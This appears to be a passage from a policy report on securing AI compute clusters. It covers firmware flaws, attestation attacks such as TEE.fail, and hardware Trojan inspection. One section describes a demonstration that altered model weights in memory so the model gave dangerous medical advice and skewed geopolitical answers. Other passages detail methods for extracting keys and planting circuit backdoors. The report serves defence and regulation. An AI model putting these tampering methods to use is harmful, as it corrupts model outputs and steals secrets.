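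One of these weaknesses had been public since 2013. The firmware also lacked several standard protections that make memory errors hard to exploit, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses and blocking code from running in memory meant for data. NVIDIA regards these protections as the minimum for a modern system and found that their absence made the attacks easier.

Secure Boot was off on the test server, but turning it on would not have been enough. The team confirmed that a compromised BMC could write to the host's flash memory and disable Secure Boot. Attestation could reveal the changed setting at the next check, but by then the attacker might already have the weights. Attestation would not have flagged the BMC firmware, because the flaws were in the official release. Code that an attacker injects into a running BMC also leaves unchanged the stored copy that the device measures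 when it starts.

AMI fixed the flaws that NVIDIA reported, but attackers have used a different flaw in AMI's BMC firmware, CVE-2024-54085. It lets anyone who can reach the BMC's management interface bypass the login and take control of the server. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025, about three months after AMI released a fix. CISA did not identify the attackers or victims, and the listing does not show how common such attacks are.

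In September 2025, Binarly, a firmware security company, disclosed two flaws in how Supermicro's BMCs check updates. An attacker with administrator access to the BMC could install altered firmware that the BMC accepted as genuine. One flaw bypassed a fix Supermicro had released that January, and the other also defeated the board's hardware root of trust. As with the counterfeit Cisco switches, attestation would reveal the change only if a component outside the attacker's control measured the firmware.

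### A flaw in the code that starts the server

The most widespread recent example is a flaw in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build UEFI firmware. This firmware is the first software to run when a server starts. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), the flaw dates from April 2008 and affects the driver that loads an operating system over the network. The EDK II project rated its severity 9.5 out of 10.

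An attacker needs no password but must be on the local network and reach the server while it starts, which takes seconds to a few minutes. The attacker can reliably crash the start-up, but needs to know the server's exact firmware build to run code. In a laboratory, Google's researchers made a machine load an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on.

Operators often set up many servers at once by booting them over the network, so a cluster is most exposed during commissioning. An attacker would need access to the installation network, which one altered switch or network card could provide. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, notes that the attack requires tuning for the target hardware. That is less of an obstacle in an AI cluster, where hundreds of servers may run the same build. One implant that inspectors missed could therefore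 compromise many clean servers before the operator accepts any of them.

Later attestation might not expose the damage, because the attacker's code runs inside the firmware that measures the operating system and could interfere with those measurements.

Earlier reviews and tests had missed the flaw. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and other projects had tested it with large amounts of automatically generated data. The package containing the driver had also had no designated maintainer since mid-2023.

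### How quickly an accepted cluster becomes unsafe

The two companies that found the flaw planned to announce it in January 2027. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) reports that AMI revealed it early by publicly posting a fix. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) lists what server makers have done since.

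| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Google finds the flaw with a review system built on its Gemini models |
| Early September | An unreleased Anthropic model finds it from the code alone |
| September | AMI posts a description and a fix in public |
| October 15 | EDK II's maintainers adopt a fix |
| October 22 | They publish a security advisory |
| November 11–13 | HPE builds corrected firmware for several server lines |
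| Early December | Supermicro has fixes for some models, but offers many older boards a fix only on request |

A cluster that passed every check on October 1 would have had a publicly known critical flaw three weeks later, even if nobody had touched it. An operator with HPE servers would then have waited about three more weeks for a fix. Others may wait much longer. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use, and ThreatRoundup reports the company's estimate of 6 to 12 months or more for critical UEFI fixes. By early December, public exploit code had reportedly appeared in three online repositories, though nobody had reported a real attack.

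AI is likely to make such disclosures more common. Google and Anthropic found the same flaw independently within about four months, so an attacker with similar tools could have found it too. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-50T0MN89 · uboot* describes another serious flaw, which the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found in U-Boot, a start-up program used in many BMCs. An attacker who could get a device to load a malicious start-up file might take control of the device. AI reviews may eventually remove most of the old flaws, but operators will have many fixes to install first.

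A simple model shows what this means for a licence. Suppose researchers disclose serious flaws in a cluster's firmware at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and each fix takes L years to arrive. Then

average number of known, unfixed flaws = λL

chance of no new disclosure in t years = e^(−λt)

If each of the GB300 rack's ten firmware files had one serious flaw disclosed every two years, λ would be 5 per year. The cluster would have about a 29% chance of going three months without a new disclosure. If fixes took six months, it would have an average of 2.5 known, unfixed flaws and would be free of them about 8% of the time.

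The rate is invented, and many flaws would be hard to exploit in a well-isolated cluster. Still, a licence that banned all known flaws would put most operators in violation most of the time. A better rule would set deadlines for installing fixes once they are available and require temporary protection until then.

### Changing a model's answers from below

Firmware flaws can threaten a model's behaviour as well as the secrecy of its weights. Eclypsium published a demonstration of this in partnership with NVIDIA on October 29, 2026. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes it as a compromise that ordinary security tools would not detect.

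The researchers changed a model's weights after the computer had loaded them into memory. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), one change raised the probability the model gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said such an attack could take less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

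The attacker must already control a component with enough privilege to write to host or GPU memory. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers. An attacker could also get in through firmware or management processors. The demonstration is therefore good evidence of the harm a compromised component can do, but weak evidence of how easy it is to compromise one.

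It also shows a limit of start-up checks. Even if the operator verified every piece of firmware and the file containing the weights, the attacker could still change the copy of the weights in memory afterwards. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the report, which calls this an "integrity gap". The effects could be subtle. Geller cites the report's warning that an altered model might write software that checks security certificates less strictly.

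According to 何, two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. However, Eclypsium sells security checks for AI infrastructure. It also has a business connection to NVIDIA, having announced that it had joined the company's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025).

NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about these scenarios and that strong memory protections can block them. If so, an assessor should test the protections instead of accepting a report that they are on. Secure Blink, a security company, describes motherboards whose genuine firmware reported that protection against direct memory access was active when the firmware had failed to turn it on properly. An attacker with physical access could exploit this flaw while the machine started. Assessors could extend the memory-isolation test described earlier by also trying to change the protected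 data.

### Minimum versions

The simplest addition to attestation is a list of the oldest firmware version the regulator will accept for each device. Attestation already reports the version, so the operator can check every machine automatically. The list should also cover devices that cannot attest, such as power-shelf controllers.

Requiring a minimum firmware version helps only if a fixed version exists. When EDK II's maintainers published their advisory, most operators had nothing to install. The regulator could set a deadline that starts when the server maker releases a fix, perhaps 30 days for a critical flaw. Until then, the operator would have to block the attack route. For the EDK II flaw, that could mean isolating the installation network and turning off network booting on servers that can start from a local disk. Red Hat says systems already running are not exposed through this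 route, so the regulator would have no reason to shut down a whole cluster.

The new version may also be unsafe. Researchers later found a way around Supermicro's January 2025 fix, but a cluster running that version would have satisfied any minimum set at the time. Vendors also often bundle fixes into large updates, which may change settings or stop other components from working, according to an Eclypsium podcast. The operator therefore needs to test an update on a few machines first, and too short a deadline would encourage it to skip the test.

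Attackers can also reinstall old signed versions that have known defects. Ars Technica's *Microsoft’s Secure Boot has been broken for a decade* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm ESET found 11 start-up programs that remained signed by Microsoft despite known defects, and that attackers could use them to bypass Secure Boot. A licence should require the operator to install the maker's list of revoked software and, where the hardware allows it, to block downgrades. An assessor could test the block by trying to install an old signed version, which the device should refuse. However, blocking downgrades also stops the operator from going back to the old version if the new one fails.

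### Independent firmware review

Requiring a minimum firmware version protects against flaws that someone has already found. To find others before delivery, a regulator could require an outside laboratory to review the firmware. The Open Compute Project runs a scheme for this called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). The project approves laboratories, and a device maker hires one to examine its firmware and publish a short signed report. The report includes a hash of the reviewed firmware, so an operator can confirm before installation that it has the same file.

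An outside laboratory can check the code for mistakes, which the maker's signature cannot do. But the maker chooses and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory may be reluctant to report too many problems. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning laboratories itself and setting the scope of each review.

The amount of code is a harder problem. Binarly (2026) counted about 8.9 million lines in one BMC firmware package after converting it back from machine code, compared with 6.5 million for a standard Linux kernel measured in the same way. At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about 22 years of full-time work to read it all once. Reviewers therefore have to choose what to examine, and they can miss a serious flaw even in code they have read, as happened with EDK II.

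A licence could specify where they should start. Code that handles network data before anyone has logged in should come first, since it contained both the EDK II flaw and one of the worst flaws in NVIDIA's study. The code that checks updates and any function that lets a BMC write to its host would come next. The regulator could also require a search with current AI models, because two of them found flaws that human auditors had missed. It should repeat the search as models improve, and each new firmware version would need at least a review of the changes.

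Review also fails if nobody fixes the flaws the laboratory finds. CERT/CC (2026), which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, told the hardware maker Gigabyte on April 8, 2026, about a start-up flaw that could let unauthorised software run even with Secure Boot on. Gigabyte's statement confirming the problem is dated July 8, three months later. A report with unresolved serious flaws should therefore block acceptance unless the operator can show that an attacker could not reach those flaws in its cluster.

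### Reflashing on arrival

Reflashing means overwriting a device's firmware with a fresh copy. The operator would get the files directly from the maker, check their signatures and install them on every device before connecting it to the cluster. This could remove malicious firmware that someone added in a warehouse, even if earlier checks missed it. Reflashing also puts every machine on the same approved version, which makes later comparisons easier.

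The main weakness of overwriting firmware is that the device being overwritten often controls the process. A compromised BMC could report a successful update and keep the malicious code. For a small number of suspect machines, a technician can write directly to the flash chip with an external tool, although this means opening the server. For the rest, the operator should use a separate security chip to measure the new firmware, where the hardware has one. Devices that keep a spare copy of their firmware need both copies replaced, because a fault could make them start from the old one.

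Reflashing doesn't remove an extra chip on the board or a Trojan in a processor. It also reinstalls any flaw in the official release, and an attacker who broke into the maker's build system could supply malicious firmware to every operator at once. If power fails during the update, the device may stop working. If a device fails attestation, the operator should save its existing firmware before reflashing, since that copy may be the only evidence of who tampered with it.

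### Closed management ports

Most attacks on BMCs start with a connection to the management interface, so the operator can keep attackers from exploiting many unknown flaws by making that interface hard to reach. Besides the isolated management network described earlier, a licence could require the operator to turn off unused remote-access services, replace default passwords and limit BMC access to a few administrative machines. An assessor could run scans of every BMC, starting from each part of the cluster in turn, and fail any that responded unexpectedly.

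A BMC may still be reachable from inside its own server. An attacker could exploit the AMI flaw on CISA's list through the internal connection between the host and the BMC, as well as over the network. This matters most for a cloud company that rents out whole servers, because a customer with full control of the host might attack the BMC and leave malicious code for the next customer. The operator should disable the internal connection where possible or restrict what the host can request.

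Closing ports can also slow repairs, since staff use the same interfaces to restart failed machines. They may reopen a port during an emergency and forget to close it. An update can restore the factory settings, so a scan at acceptance is weak evidence of the cluster's state a year later.

### Rechecks after updates

A licence should treat acceptance as temporary. After each firmware update, the operator would restart the device, attest it again against the new reference values, and repeat the port scan and memory protection tests. The restart matters because some devices keep running the old version until they restart, even after the new one is stored.

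Some rechecks should happen even when nothing in the cluster has changed. If CISA reports that attackers are using a flaw, or a maker withdraws a firmware version, the operator should search its inventory for affected devices within a day or two. It would then tell the regulator how many it has, whether an attacker could reach them, and when it expects to fix them. This depends on an accurate inventory and on makers disclosing which products contain shared code such as EDK II.

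Even with frequent rechecks, an attacker could change weights in memory just after one check and restore them before the next. To make this harder, the operator could compare the weights in memory with the original file at random times, using a component that the host does not control. The operator could also rerun a sample of the model's answers, as described earlier.

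## Can attestation be trusted after someone has handled the machine?

Research published since autumn 2025 shows that an attacker can defeat the root of trust on some server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. This weakens the case made by supporters of attestation, who argue that an attacker in a warehouse would still have to defeat a device's root of trust. An attacker who copies the key that signs a processor's reports can forge a valid report for any firmware. The research does not apply equally to every device in a cluster, because devices keep their keys in different places.

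### Three attacks on server memory

Intel and AMD server processors can set aside a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE lets different parties run the chip, secure it, and control the data. The processor encrypts the TEE's data in memory and signs reports to prove that the protection is on.

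Researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail in October 2025. It defeats this protection with an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data going to and from memory. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values and work out a secret from them.

*Poster*, a summary of work by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports successful attacks on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 server processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeons and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. Earlier researchers had put the cost of the attack equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which an attacker with a stolen or intercepted machine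 could get by booting the machine from their own drive.

On Intel machines, the team extracted the key that certifies a processor's attestation keys, even though the processor had all the latest security updates and Intel's highest trust rating. With this key, the team could sign reports for software that had no protection. On AMD machines, the team extracted a signing key from encryption software inside a protected virtual machine, which shows that secrets there are not safe, but it did not extract the key that signs AMD's own reports.

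Two similar attacks had appeared a few weeks earlier:

| Attack | Memory type | Protection defeated | Cost of equipment | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Redirects memory addresses |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data |

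According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), the WireTap attack came from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and the Battering RAM attack from KU Leuven and Birmingham. WireTap yielded a key for forging attestation reports. KU Leuven said Battering RAM needs only limited physical access to the motherboard.

The attacks are quick enough to carry out during a shipment. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. At 15 minutes each, one attacker could copy keys from about 30 servers in eight hours, not counting the time to open and close them.

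Someone could install a Battering RAM interposer in transit, let the server pass its acceptance tests, and activate the interposer after the model weights arrive. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the device's inventors as saying that it turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch". Factory photographs would not show an interposer added after the server left the factory. For servers with removable memory, a licence could require staff to open each machine on arrival and look at the memory slots, which is much faster than an X-ray.

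### How an unprotected system passed NVIDIA's check

NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on two reports, one from the host processor about the protected virtual machine and one from the GPU about itself. Chuang and colleagues forged the first with their stolen Intel key and used a genuine report from a GPU in another computer for the second. Dstack, a software kit for running applications in TEEs, accepted both as coming from one machine. The team then ran two applications, including a chatbot interface, without any of the protection the reports described.

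The team did not need to break the GPU's own key. A fresh nonce does not prevent this kind of substitution, because an attacker can forward the nonce to a distant GPU and return its response. The verifier must also confirm that the response comes from the GPU installed in the machine being checked.

Detecting a report borrowed from a GPU outside the cluster is easier for an operator during commissioning than for a remote customer. The operator has a list of the GPUs it bought and can query them all at the same time on a network with no outside connection. Every GPU on the list should answer exactly once. A borrowed report would fail because its GPU is not on the list, and the attacker would have no way to forward the nonce to that GPU.

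### Which findings matter for a new cluster

A customer uses confidential-computing attestation to check whether a session is protected, but an operator accepting a delivery mainly wants to know whether each device has genuine firmware. GPUs, network cards and the security chips in switch trays sign their firmware reports with their own keys, and none of the three attacks extracted any of those keys. So the attacks are weak evidence against firmware attestation for most of an AI rack.

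The risk also depends on the host processor. NVIDIA's DGX B200 servers have fifth-generation Xeons, which TEE.fail affects. A GB300 rack has NVIDIA's Grace processors, whose memory is soldered in place, so an interposer made for a memory slot would not fit. That gives some protection, but Grace might not resist an attack designed for it.

For affected processors, the main danger is that someone copies a key while the server is in transit, then removes the interposer. The server would arrive with genuine firmware and nothing extra on the board, so it would pass attestation and inspection. If an AI developer later rents the cluster and sends its weights only to machines with a valid report, the attacker could use the copied key to make a different machine look like one of the operator's servers and receive the weights.

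Resetting the processor's identity on arrival could prevent this. Intel offers a factory reset for this purpose, and the Ritual author explains that it gives the platform a new identifier. A certificate that names the new identifier will not match reports forged under the old one. A licence could require the reset after staff have inspected the memory slots and before the first attestation. If the reset came before the inspection, an interposer still in place could capture the new key too.

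An attacker may not even have to open the server. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret behind AMD's attestation keys from a third-generation EPYC processor, known as Milan. AMD combines this secret with the firmware version to produce each signing key, which is meant to stop old, flawed firmware from signing as a newer version. Shen and Qin loaded old firmware with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, then exploited missing write protection in the hardware that holds the secret. They could then forge a report for any firmware version.

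The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware. Shen and Qin rewrote it through the BMC, so an integrator's technician could do the same over a network. A later firmware update would not help, because the attacker could also calculate the new version's key. AMD acknowledged the first flaw and published a security notice in May 2026.

AMD's Milan processors date from 2021, so they are unlikely to be in a new GPU server, but an operator might reuse older machines for storage or management. A regulator could keep a list of processors whose keys attackers can extract and reject attestation reports from those processors.

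### The makers' reply

Intel responded that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* says both companies had also considered the two earlier attacks out of scope.

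This is a reasonable position for a server that has always been in a guarded data centre. An intruder would have to get past guards and biometric locks, install the device on a running machine and leave without anyone noticing. But the makers assume that the data centre's owner controls access to the server, which isn't true before delivery. An operator therefore has no promise from Intel or AMD that covers the weeks a server spends in factories, trucks and warehouses.

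Thiergart and colleagues list the exclusion of physical attacks as one of the gaps between current accelerators and SL5. They want accelerators to prove their identity to one another without relying on the host. This would make a forged host report less useful, but only in future chips. For now, guarded shipping is the only protection before delivery.

### What changed in 2026

The weak memory encryption still has no hardware fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the encryption on current processors through an update. Intel's older design for PCs varied the encryption with every write and resisted these attacks, but it protected only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version can protect a terabyte. In September, Sakurai (2026) concluded in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust fix was "not realistic as of 2026".

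New designs try to prove who has custody of a machine. In Sakurai's system, the owner signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. A verifier checks the processor's report as usual, then confirms that its identifier matches the owner's certificate. An attacker with a key from another processor would fail the second check. The extra step took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. Sakurai's prototype also supports AMD and Arm, though the Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

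Intel has a similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsements, which works only with Intel processors. Ritual reported that the tools for it had not yet been released, but by September Sakurai reported that Intel was shipping the system with its attestation software. AMD offers cloud companies special signing keys that tie a report to the company, but it apparently doesn't offer them to other organisations.

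An operator could use these certificates to record that a server has passed inspection, much as Apple does for its own servers. They would not help if an attacker had copied the server's key before the operator certified it. Sakurai explicitly leaves protection against supply-chain compromise to the owner and suggests a factory reset at deployment.

### If someone steals or misuses the maker's keys

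Even a device that nobody has touched depends on keys held by its maker. The consequences of a theft depend on which key it is:

| Stolen key | What the thief could do | What could still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | Make devices accept malicious firmware | The firmware's hash would not match the reference value |
| Key that signs reference values | Approve the hash of malicious firmware | Another operator's copy of the reference values |
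| Key that certifies devices | Give counterfeits a valid identity | More certificates than chips in the factory's records |

A thief with the first two keys could make malicious firmware pass both secure boot and attestation. In 2023, criminals who had broken into the PC maker MSI published some of its private firmware-signing keys online. A weak signature check can have the same effect without a theft. In February 2025, Google found an insecure hash in AMD's check on processor microcode, which could let an attacker load a malicious version, according to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

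The SL5 draft would increase this dependence on the manufacturer. It requires accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer and to verify the signature with keys built into the hardware. This defends well against a compromised host, but the operator cannot replace those keys if the manufacturer loses control of them.

A government could also force a maker to cooperate. Ritual argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of their processors, and that a US national security letter could compel them to hand over keys, though it calls this speculative. The technical part is plausible, since Sakurai also describes the maker as knowing either the attestation key or the secret behind it. The legal part is weaker because national security letters cover only certain customer records, so a government would probably need a different power.

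If a chip generates its own secret, the maker has no copy to hand over, but a government could still order the maker to certify a fake device or sign altered firmware. A US operator may not worry much about such an order from its own government, but a foreign buyer of American chips has more reason to, as China's questions about the H20 showed.

### Remedies and how far they have got

A public log would make secretly signed firmware harder to use. The maker would publish the hash of every firmware release in a log that anyone can read and nobody can alter, and verifiers would reject firmware that was not in the log. To attack one operator, a thief or a coerced maker would have to list the malicious version in the log, where researchers could find it if they examined the entries.

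Adoption is partial. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines and signs its measurements, but the Ritual author notes that Google has not released the source code and that outsiders cannot rebuild the file to check it. This firmware is also only one layer of the system, and a regulator checking an AI cluster would need similar logs from the makers of GPUs, network cards and BMCs.

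If firmware needed a second signature, a thief with one stolen key could not pass off a tampered version as genuine. Caliptra, the open root of trust, can require a signature from the device's owner as well as the maker, but this works only on new chips that include it. A quicker option is to add the second signature to the reference values. The laboratories in the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. scheme already sign reports that contain firmware hashes. A licence could require verifiers to accept a version only if both the maker and a laboratory had signed its hash. The thief would then have to deceive the laboratory or steal its key too. Urgent security fixes would need a faster procedure, since waiting weeks for a laboratory could leave the cluster exposed.

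An independent verifier can enforce these rules even if the maker's own service would not. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a public draft from the research organisation MITRE, defines separate roles for collecting reference values, comparing them with a device's measurements and making the final decision. This makes it easier to give each task to a different organisation.

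The MITRE design runs the comparison inside or next to the protected area of the machine under test, so that sensitive data stays there. That is a poor choice for commissioning, because an attacker who has defeated the protected area might also be able to falsify the result. The first comparison should run on a separate computer that did not arrive in the same delivery.

Revocation is the most widely available remedy. NVIDIA runs a service that lists revoked certificates, and Sakurai's system lets owners revoke their own certificates without waiting for the maker. But revocation works only after someone discovers the theft. Revoking a firmware-signing key could also make devices reject genuine firmware until the maker signs it again with a new key, and some devices may have no way to accept a new key.

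If a secret is permanently built into a chip, as on Milan, replacing the chip may be the only complete remedy. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing before countries can rely on the chips' built-in security features to verify an agreement. Before approving a device, a regulator should therefore ask its maker which keys it can replace and how.

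## Can inspection find a chip whose circuit was altered?

A hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuit, leaves the firmware and keys unchanged, so secure keys and trustworthy reference values would not expose it. Supporters of source control argue that a buyer is unlikely to find a Trojan in a finished chip. Researchers have tested this claim by comparing electron microscope images of chips with the design files. They found nearly all the changes they were looking for, but the method destroys the chip, and their chips were hundreds of times smaller than a current accelerator.

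### Comparing a chip with its design file

Engineers build most digital circuits from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple operation. A library of these cells typically has a few hundred types. Filler cells, which do nothing, occupy the gaps between the working cells. The design file gives the type and position of every cell, so an attacker who can edit it before production could swap one type of cell for another or replace filler with a working cell.

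In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested whether an inspector could find such changes. The cells are in the bottommost layer of a chip, underneath the wiring, so the team worked from the back:

1. A milling machine thins the silicon on the back of the chip.
2. A chemical etches away what remains, which exposes the underside of the cells.
3. A scanning electron microscope takes several thousand images, and software stitches them together.
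4. The software lines up the stitched picture with the design file and corrects for distortion.
5. It cuts out the picture of each cell and compares it with a reference cell of the same type. Where the file shows filler, it looks for vias, the small metal plugs that connect a working cell to the wiring.

In the study described in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers could not alter finished chips, so one of them changed the design files afterwards so that they no longer matched the chips. The others searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. The files for each of the four chips had ten changes at random positions, of which four added cells and six replaced cells.

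| Chip | Cells | Area | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.1 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.8 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.1 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 1.0 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust and debris caused some of these false alarms. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a single speck can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip, so a clean room and a microscope made for imaging chips should improve the results.

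A Trojan that waits for a rare trigger usually needs extra circuitry, so the most encouraging result is that the team found all 16 added cells on the four chips. The results for replaced cells are weaker evidence because the researchers chose the replacements at random, while a real attacker would look for ones that are hard to see.

### Cells that look the same

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images to find out how well a more careful attacker could do. They described each type of cell by the positions of its vias. To get a clean pattern, they lined up 50 copies of each type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. They then compared pairs of types:

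similarity = vias that line up / all vias in the two cells

If two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 line up, the similarity is 0.75. A similarity of 1 means the patterns are the same.

This method caught all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the earlier method missed. It also reduced false alarms about replaced cells from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometre chip. But on the 65-nanometre chip, false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together, since they fail for different reasons.

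The perfect score was partly luck. In all four libraries, the researchers found cells that do different things but look the same or almost the same, and none of the random replacements swapped a cell for one that looks identical. Most of the lookalikes are logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it. Another example is an XOR cell, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell, which outputs 1 when they match.

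| Library | Average similarity | Pairs with identical vias | Closest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | XOR and XNOR |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | None | XOR and XNOR (0.97) |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | Cells that supply a constant 1 and a constant 0 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | Buffer and inverter |

The team used lookalike cells to build a backdoor into Ibex, a small open-source processor also used in OpenTitan. They swapped two cells in a 28-nanometre layout and three in a 65-nanometre layout. After the swap, the circuit that checks whether a program may use protected resources approved every request, so any program could read secret keys or bypass secure boot.

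The backdoor exists only in layout files and has never been manufactured. The researchers checked their layouts in timing simulations and relied on the existing images to judge what the altered chips would look like. The swaps needed no new wiring, so an attacker with access to the layout files could make them without disturbing the rest of the design.

This backdoor is also fairly crude. It is always on, so a test that attempted a forbidden operation would expose it. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that a version with a secret trigger would need many more changed cells, which would give an inspector more to find. The 65-nanometre version should be somewhat easier to see, because no two cells in that library match exactly.

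### Why a better microscope may not help

Dorschel's team thinks the main weakness is in the cell library, whereas Puschner's team had partly blamed poor image quality for its misses. Combining images of 50 copies of a cell removes most of the noise, yet some pairs of cells still had identical via patterns, so even a perfect image of the same kind would show no difference in their vias. Photographing the lowest layer of wiring from the front would add little, since an XOR cell and its XNOR counterpart can have their contacts in the same places.

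Cells in the 28-nanometre library were also more alike on average than those in the other three. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as features shrink, because denser cells have more regular patterns. Their prediction rests on four libraries, only one of them at 28 nanometres, so it is weak evidence about a 4-nanometre chip.

They propose that designers avoid the lookalike cells. Avoiding the five identical pairs in the 28-nanometre design required excluding nine types of cell. Software rebuilt the circuit from the remaining types, which increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, and changed its timing by 0.047%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

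This remedy is a small enough burden that a regulator could ask for it in future accelerators. The designer would check the library once, using the researchers' open-source software, and apply the same exclusions to every chip that uses it. Nobody can apply the remedy to a GPU already in production. A foundry could go further by designing its libraries so that no two types share a pattern, which would protect all its customers.

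### Changes below the visible layout

An attacker with more control over the foundry could leave every cell in place but change how some of them work. Chipmakers control how silicon conducts by adding traces of other elements, called dopants, which provide either negative or positive charge carriers. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, proposed using the wrong kind of dopant in a few transistors. An inverter altered this way always outputs 1, although its wires and visible shapes are unchanged.

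They applied the idea to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which produces 128-bit numbers for uses such as encryption keys. The Trojan fixed some of the generator's internal bits, leaving only 32 unpredictable. The output still passed NIST's statistical tests for randomness, and the altered circuit passed its own self-test. An attacker who knew the fixed bits would have about 4.3 billion possibilities to try, which is easy for an ordinary computer. In an AI cluster, a thief could use this weakness to decrypt a stolen drive that holds model weights.

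A second Trojan changed only the power use of two gates in an encryption circuit. The circuit's output remained correct, so testing it could not reveal the change, but someone who measured the circuit's power use could work out the secret key.

The changes are harder to see than a replaced cell, but they can be detected. A year later, in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) made a chip on the same principle and distinguished all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon with an electron microscope. They had to strip the chip down to the layer of contacts just above the transistors. Photographing that layer took up to 16 times as many images as a layer of wiring.

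Inspectors can look for dopant changes in a small part of a chip, such as its random number generator. Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging a whole chip well enough to show such changes would be costly and difficult. Becker's team thought the hardest steps for an attacker in practice would be understanding the target design and learning how its maker tests it. Foundry staff have the layout, but they may not know what each part does.

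### X-rays and infrared light

If inspectors could see inside a chip without destroying it, they could check the actual GPU that the operator plans to use. The sharpest X-ray images come from synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* (2024), researchers at its Swiss synchrotron imaged a modern chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. They used ptychography, which needs no lens. The sample moves through the beam in small overlapping steps, a detector records how the X-rays scatter at each step, and software calculates the image from those recordings.

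The image covered only a tiny piece of a chip and took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). A planned upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory cut this to an hour, the article said. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) describes new optics for the upgraded machine but still gives 4 nanometres as the resolution achieved.

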